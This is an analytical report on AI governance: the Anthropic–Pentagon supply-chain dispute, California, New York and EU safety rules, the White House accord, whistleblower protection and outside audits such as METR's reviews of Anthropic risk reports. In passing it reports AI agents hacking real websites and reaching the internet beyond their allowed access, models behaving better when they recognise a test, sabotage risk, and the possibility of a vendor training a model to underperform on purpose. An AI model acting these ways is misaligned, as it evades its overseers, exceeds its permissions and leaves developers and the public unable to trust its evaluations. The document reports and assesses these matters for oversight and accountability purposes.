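The two rulings can formally coexist. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The judges differ more sharply about motive, as Lin found punishment and the D.C. Circuit found a purchasing decision. The scope of each review may help explain this. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion, while Lin also reviewed the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both announced angrily on social media.

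On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Pentagon declined to comment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force unless a court overturns the decision.

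### The government's argument

Much of the public debate was about who should limit the military's use of AI, a question that neither court had to settle. The government's case rests on four premises:

1. Elected officials and the law decide how the country uses force.
2. A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. A vendor that can change the tool may enforce its own views through it.
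4. Such a vendor is a security risk, so the Pentagon may exclude it.

Amodei agreed with the first premise in his public refusal. That premise establishes who commands the armed forces, but it does not require every company to supply them.

Whether a restriction gives the vendor a say in military decisions depends on how it works. If a ban is agreed in advance, commanders can plan around it and buy another tool for the forbidden task. An exception that requires a phone call is much worse for them, because they could be left waiting for the vendor's approval while a missile is on its way. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but the Pentagon had a legitimate complaint about having to call for approval.

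The fear that a supplier will interfere with a tool in use is reasonable for some products. In 2022 SpaceX declined a Ukrainian request to extend its Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. SpaceX runs that network and can decide where it works. Anthropic, by contrast, has no control over a copy of Claude on a government system after delivery.

New versions are a harder case because an AI vendor could train a successor to perform badly at tasks it disapproves of, and testers might miss this. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The same risk exists with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon didn't trust it, but a vendor that states its objections in a contract is probably less likely to commit sabotage than one that keeps them to itself.

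The last premise combines two powers. The Pentagon can stop buying a product that doesn't meet its needs. Hegseth's announcement went much further, because it would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude even to answer customers' emails. The Justice Department retreated from this in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports the department's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

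Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a narrower version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason to choose another vendor, but it does not justify calling the first one a threat.

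### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case has three premises:

1. The developer knows where its model is unreliable.
2. The law has not caught up with what AI can do.
3. No company has to sell its product for every purpose.

Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails, but it can't see the Pentagon's prompts and knows much less about the conditions in which soldiers would use Claude. Ordinary arms suppliers have similar knowledge, but they usually leave the decision to the customer. The maker of a fighter jet specifies the speeds and loads at which the aircraft is safe, and the air force decides whether to exceed them in an emergency. On that model, Anthropic should have given a strong warning and let the Pentagon choose.

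There are two reasons to ban this use rather than only warn against it. The people most at risk from a faulty autonomous weapon include civilians who never agreed to that risk. A jet's limits are also much easier to measure than a language model's ability to judge who is a combatant. Still, a ban based on unreliability should end once the model is reliable enough, and Anthropic would have to say what evidence it would accept.

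Claude's unreliability is a poor argument against using it for mass surveillance, which might be more dangerous if Claude did it well. Anthropic's objection to this use therefore depends on its premise about the law, which is fairly convincing. American agencies have bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once follow only a few people through such records, but a model could combine them with other data to profile millions. A term allowing "all lawful uses" would permit any of this that the law doesn't forbid.

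Congress can still close the gap after a vendor refuses, so a refusal is compatible with the view that this is a job for Congress and not an unelected vendor. Until Congress acts, the refusal only keeps one company's product out of the activity, as with Microsoft and Unit 8200.

The freedom to refuse is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop American states from using them in lawful executions. The Defense Production Act limits this freedom by letting the government require companies to give priority to some orders for national defence. It is much less certain whether the government could also use the Act to force a company to retrain a model or give up contract terms. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not.

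The strongest premises on each side are compatible. Anthropic could refuse to sell for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy from another company, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on it, and the dispute was mainly over who had the right to set them.

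### Enforcing a restriction on the customer's network

Anthropic could not have enforced either ban by watching how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an official had used Claude to track large numbers of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, an investigation or a contractor.

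A contract can still help in these conditions, because officials who know that a use is forbidden may report it or refuse to take part, and lawyers may stop a project before it starts. These checks depend on people who work for the customer or its contractors. The vendor can sue or stop supplying new models, but only after it learns of a violation.

Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse the forbidden tasks. Training works on any network, but imperfectly, because a model often can't distinguish a lawful investigation from mass surveillance based on the records it is given. The D.C. Circuit's decision also makes this option legally dangerous for federal vendors, since the majority treated trained-in refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk. A federal vendor that wants to keep a red line can therefore either rely on a promise it can't check or train in refusals that may get it excluded.

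### What refusing cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

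The actual loss was probably much smaller than the estimate. Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month, and the government itself pointed to news of Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA also began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April. A smaller vendor might not have survived the month before the injunction, or been able to pay for two lawsuits.

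The September ruling prolonged the uncertainty for Anthropic's customers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the Justice Department said the California designation required, but a cautious company may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a Pentagon project.

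Hegseth's January order also changes the terms for other vendors, because it applies to all the Pentagon's AI contracts. A vendor negotiating one now knows what happened to Anthropic when it refused. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A vendor can still publish a red line against some military use, but anyone relying on it should ask whether the vendor's government contracts contain the same words.

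## What laws and government agreements require of a vendor's internal arrangements

For years, no law required an AI company to have a safety framework, a safety officer or a board committee. California and the European Union now require some of these arrangements from the largest developers, and New York will from January 2027. In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a White House agreement that adds promises on audits and board oversight.

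### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), this was the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies, after Newsom vetoed a different bill the year before.

The law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model. The company must also describe the internal governance that ensures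 staff carry out these processes.

SB 53 leaves the design of that governance to the company. It does not require a safety officer, a board committee or two signatures on a release, so Anthropic's named officer and Google's unnamed "governance function" could both satisfy it. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away provisions on liability.

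*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind such a light law. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, but makes them disclose evidence and checks their claims. The evidence can later inform stricter rules. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, so they know the subject well but have some stake in it.

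Checking depends on what companies must report. Developers must tell the emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

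This is a serious weakness, because near misses are much more common than disasters and regulators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. The alerts at OpenAI in May and June 2026 were near misses. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. The legislature may have changed the law since then, so its details are worth checking before relying on them.

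#### Complaints and a lawsuit

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

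OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it wrote the ambiguous wording. Since SB 53 penalises a company for departing from its own framework, a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. Google's three sentences on governance, for example, would be very hard to violate. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail a framework needs. Requiring a lot of detail would remove much of the advantage of being vague.

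The same group made a second complaint in September, after the release of Astra. It claimed that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to settle than the first, because it depends mainly on whether OpenAI published the documents.

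When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, it relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled customers by saying it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments. If a court agrees, vendors could face penalties for untrue descriptions of their safety procedures even when no one was physically injured. Unfair competition law also applies to vendors too small to be covered by SB 53. It carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could reach $1 million if a court counted 400 misled customers as separate violations.

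California has struggled to get information from OpenAI even with legal powers to demand it. The state's attorney general announced a formal demand for evidence at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). In its lawsuit, the state complains that OpenAI has answered such demands with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

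### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Both laws cover similar developers and require them to publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A permanent office could question a company about its framework before anything goes wrong, which the attorney general, who has many other duties, is less likely to do.

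Illinois has also passed a law on frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal law could override all three. Congress has tried before to block state rules on AI but remains at an impasse, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules are more detailed about who does what inside a company. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra duties if their general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused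 to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- **Oversight:** the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risk.
- **Ownership:** executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research or product, manage it.
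- **Support and monitoring:** at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the risk owners and checks their work. That executive may not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

The rule on monitoring could be a problem for Anthropic because Jared Kaplan, whom it appointed Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also its chief science officer. Anthropic can comply by giving the monitoring role to another executive. But if Kaplan still holds both posts, one of the two people who approve its risk reports also has a senior role in the research that creates the risk.

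A signatory must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI has made the directors of its Irish company responsible for overseeing risk under EU rules, so European officials could reasonably ask what staff those directors have and what they learned about the Hugging Face breach.

Google's statement that it has clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows the wording of Commitment 8. Signatories must explain how they actually divide roles in the framework they give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they may publish only a summary. European officials may therefore know who approves a Google model while a hospital buying it does not.

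Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act itself. For the company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Article 17 and high-risk systems

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and some medical uses, to have a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports. It must include an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for under each procedure. Small firms may use simpler arrangements.

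These duties generally fall on the company that sells the high-risk system under its own name. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, it needs the accountability framework itself. Even an excellent safety committee at the model's developer would not help the small firm comply.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including some medical devices. National authorities will then be able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Until December 2027, a European buyer of a hiring tool cannot assume that anyone at the vendor has formal responsibility under the Act for the tool's risks.

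### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). The signatories included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell many of these companies' models to businesses, did not sign.

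The text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four things:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team with the authority to make sure those controls work and that staff fix any problems;
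3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

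The agreement sets no penalties, names nobody to enforce it and gives auditors no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive the first report three years later and still have kept its promise. The published text also does not define "independent" for auditors or board committees. OpenAI's existing safety committee might meet a loose definition but not a strict one, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

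The president's AI task force negotiated the dates. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over military use, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might be able to act against a vendor that falsely announced an audit. But Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

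Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. The second remark sits awkwardly with the accord's third commitment, which is to let outsiders examine how the models are controlled. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. The signatories also acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

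Critics said the terms left companies to regulate themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre for internet research, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

As critics say, nothing in the accord forces a company to keep its commitments. But an auditor and a board committee could still be useful, since SB 53 requires neither. Federal officials can also see whether each company has met the deadlines, though they cannot punish a company that misses them. The accord will be much more useful if the companies publish the auditors' names, instructions and findings.

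| | Who is covered | What must exist inside the company | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties need revenue above $500 million | A published framework and internal governance to carry it out | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar large developers | A published framework | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
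| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Companies that signed | Four separate roles, with resources | European Commission, through the AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | An accountability framework | National authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Controls, a safety team, an auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None | First dates are 31 December and 31 January |

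### Protection for staff who report breaches

Outside authorities will often need an employee to tell them that a company has ignored its own rules. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If they sue over retaliation and show that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

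Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who uses it a monthly update and tell directors and officers about the reports at least quarterly. This rule would make it harder for executives to hide a problem from the board, if somebody reports it.

The main limitation of the whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor would not qualify, and an engineer in another team who notices that colleagues skipped a test might not either. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other Californian law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but a reckless release may not be illegal.

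SB 53 also limits the people to whom employees can safely report, and neither outside evaluators nor journalists are on the list. The law might therefore not help Tomek Korbak even if OpenAI did dismiss him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. That is his account of the dismissal, but not the company's. Adding to the list independent evaluators who already work with the company under a confidentiality agreement would be a modest and useful change.

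Companies can also silence people through contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred anyone who signed from mentioning that the terms existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the GPT-4 tests in India, left without signing and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

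Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from them. The threat had probably worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because people with a lot of money at stake had reason to keep quiet.

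Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and in October 2024 it added a promise to its safety policy that any non-disparagement clause it offers will leave people free to raise safety concerns in public and to disclose that the clause exists. The promise goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it allows former employees to speak to journalists. But Anthropic can change its policy, so employees would be safer with the same words in their contracts.

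The EU's general whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public.

### Whether an executive can be personally liable

None of these laws sets a specific penalty for an executive who approves a dangerous release. The company pays the fines, so its stockholders ultimately bear the cost. Executives can still be liable under older legal rules if they personally ordered or took part in a wrongful act, but not merely because they hold a senior post.

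Two plaintiffs are trying to use this principle against Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June over ChatGPT, names him and several OpenAI companies as defendants. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, has also sued him, alleging in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that Altman intentionally curtailed safety testing to get the product to market. Brooks would have to prove what Altman himself decided. California's suit names no executive, but it includes 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets a plaintiff add people later.

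Such proof usually comes from internal records. Duball cites a New York Times report on emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, months before the Hugging Face breach, while staff concerns about security went unheeded. Such emails could support a claim against whoever wrote them. Similarly, an executive is easier to sue if the company names the person who approves each release than if it names only a "governance function". This puts executives at more open companies at greater risk, a disadvantage legislators could remove by requiring every large developer to name the approver.

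Directors also risk being sued by their own company's stockholders. Delaware law lets companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a board that knowingly ignores a safety problem can lose that protection. Even then, directors rarely pay with their own money. Insurers, for example, covered the $237.5 million settlement over Boeing's 737 MAX.

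A stock market listing adds another kind of liability. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". American securities law lets investors sue directors, and the officers who sign such a filing, if it contains a materially false statement. An executive who exaggerated the company's safeguards in the filing could be personally liable to investors who lost money, but not to members of the public harmed by a model.

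Laws in other industries go further. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must personally certify its accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. British banks must give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. A similar rule for AI could require whoever approves a release to certify that the company has followed its safety framework. Some capable people might refuse the job, and others might delay useful models to protect themselves. Limiting the penalty to knowingly false certificates would reduce both problems, because executives would not be punished for honest mistakes about a model's risks.

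## Audits, certificates and scorecards: what outsiders have been able to check

Outside checks on a vendor can cover three different things: whether it has a safety procedure, whether its staff followed it, and whether the product is safe enough. An auditor visiting Larkfield, the invented vendor that released a model before finishing its biology test, would have found a sound rule and a clear breach of it. But the auditor could not have said whether the model was dangerous, because only the unfinished test could have shown that.

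Most of the evidence now available concerns procedures. The table gives the most that each kind can establish.

| Evidence | Does a procedure exist? | Did staff follow it? | Is the product safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, on how a company manages AI | Yes | Partly, from samples | No |
| SOC 2 report, on how a company protects data | Yes | Only in a "Type 2" report | No |
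| Outside review of a vendor's compliance with its own policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside review of a risk report | Partly | Partly | An opinion, on the risks the reviewer examined |
| Public scorecard | If the vendor has published it | Rarely | Partly, from public tests |

### Internal audit and the three lines

Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model, which divides the control of risk among three groups: staff who manage the risks of their own work, specialists who challenge them, and internal auditors who check both. These groups correspond to three of the roles in the EU's Code of Practice. The auditors report to the board, so the chief executive cannot easily suppress their findings.

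In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the guide to ethics boards, applied the three-lines model to AI companies. At an AI vendor, the researchers who train a system would manage its risks, and a safety officer's team would oversee that work. An internal auditor could then check whether the safety team had seen the full test results before it approved a release.

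Schuett thought the model would help companies find risks that nobody was covering. An auditor whose job was to track warnings from one team to another might have noticed such a gap at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett added that internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and could receive complaints from whistleblowers. Both would help a board that otherwise hears mainly from executives. But internal auditors are still employees, few of them know how to judge a test of a model's hacking abilities, and they are of little use if the board doesn't want to hear from them.

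Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its safety policy but does not say who does them. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that, besides the late tests mentioned earlier, some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so the model may have looked weaker than it was. It also reported that the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk. Outsiders could not check that judgement, but the company did publish failures that nobody else would have found.

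### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and a process for correcting mistakes. An outside certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or ban any dangerous ability. In principle, a company could identify a serious risk, record that senior managers had accepted it, and keep its certificate. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for a cloud service may not cover the laboratory where researchers train the models.

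Anthropic announced its certificate, from the American assessment firm Schellman, in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their cloud and AI services. In an account of its safety work, Anthropic describes accredited certifications as "independent validation" of its risk framework. The phrase is fair if it means that a certifier found a working system for managing risk, but too strong if readers take it to mean that the certifier agreed with Anthropic's judgements about which risks are acceptable.

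SOC 2 is older and narrower. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accurate processing of data. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have SOC 2 reports for their business services.

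A hospital could learn from a Type 2 report whether people who leave the vendor lose access to patients' data, but not whether the model recommends the wrong dose.

Auditors have started to combine the two kinds of checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the AICPA and the company AIUC now pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. This comes closer to testing the product, because testers try to make the agent fail. But an agent that passes can still fail against an attack they didn't try.

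### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further than a certificate by letting outsiders criticise its reasoning about catastrophic risk. The July 2026 version of its policy requires such a review only when the risk report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace all the company's researchers) and the public version leaves out so much that an outside reader could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic's trust can request a review at any other time.

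Anthropic's rules on who may do the review are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

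The rules on timing are weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. It will only "try to work toward" finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report. The chief executive and the safety officer have normally made their decision by then.

#### What METR found

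METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's reports. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work on their own initiative. METR saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal team of critics whether the cuts were appropriate.

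In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misbehaviour by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. However, it had reservations about the evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because it could not yet replace even a junior AI researcher. The model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so they no longer showed much, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

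- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could soon do the job would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low.
- The form told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to help rule the danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the others. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but thought people might give safer answers in conversation.
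- One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose what to study, research could speed up dangerously without being fully automated.

Despite all this, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it had its own test results and the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic lacked the evidence from public use when it released the model. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than the reasoning behind it, and a reviewer working before the release would have had to ask for more evidence.

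The arrangement had other limits. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, about twice the 30 days in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants the company to be able to remove only sensitive details, and Anthropic's written policy now describes the company's control that way.

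#### What the review did not cover

METR examined only the part of the February risk report that dealt with automated research. In August, Anthropic disclosed a serious mistake in another part. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors who rate the model's answers had been using versions without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not considered these rating platforms as a source of risk. It thought real harm was very unlikely, but raised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". It also warned that there were probably similar problems it did not know about.

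METR could hardly have found this, because it had not reviewed the sections on biological and chemical weapons. A reader who knew only that "METR reviewed the risk report" might have assumed that the review covered those sections.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring because it disclosed so much that Anthropic could have withheld. But he doubted the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. During testing, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's breach prompted it to look back. The trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should do so next time. That seems right, particularly after a correction to the previous report.

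Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review would cover matters that METR's reviews mostly do not, such as whether the right people approved a decision, but not whether the decision was good. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result, and as of late May 2026 its public log of policy updates contained no such result.

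### How deep an audit can go

An "audit" can mean two weeks of testing one model or several years inside a company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a scale to distinguish such audits, with four "AI Assurance Levels" defined in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Miles Brundage, who now works at AVERI, once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

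| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could detect | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little confidential information about it | Some honest mistakes about that system | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, training logs and records of decisions; staff in several departments | More mistakes, including in how the company works | Expected by mid-2026 |
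| 3, high | Several years | All models, and anything else that causes concern | Subtle mistakes and some deception | No |
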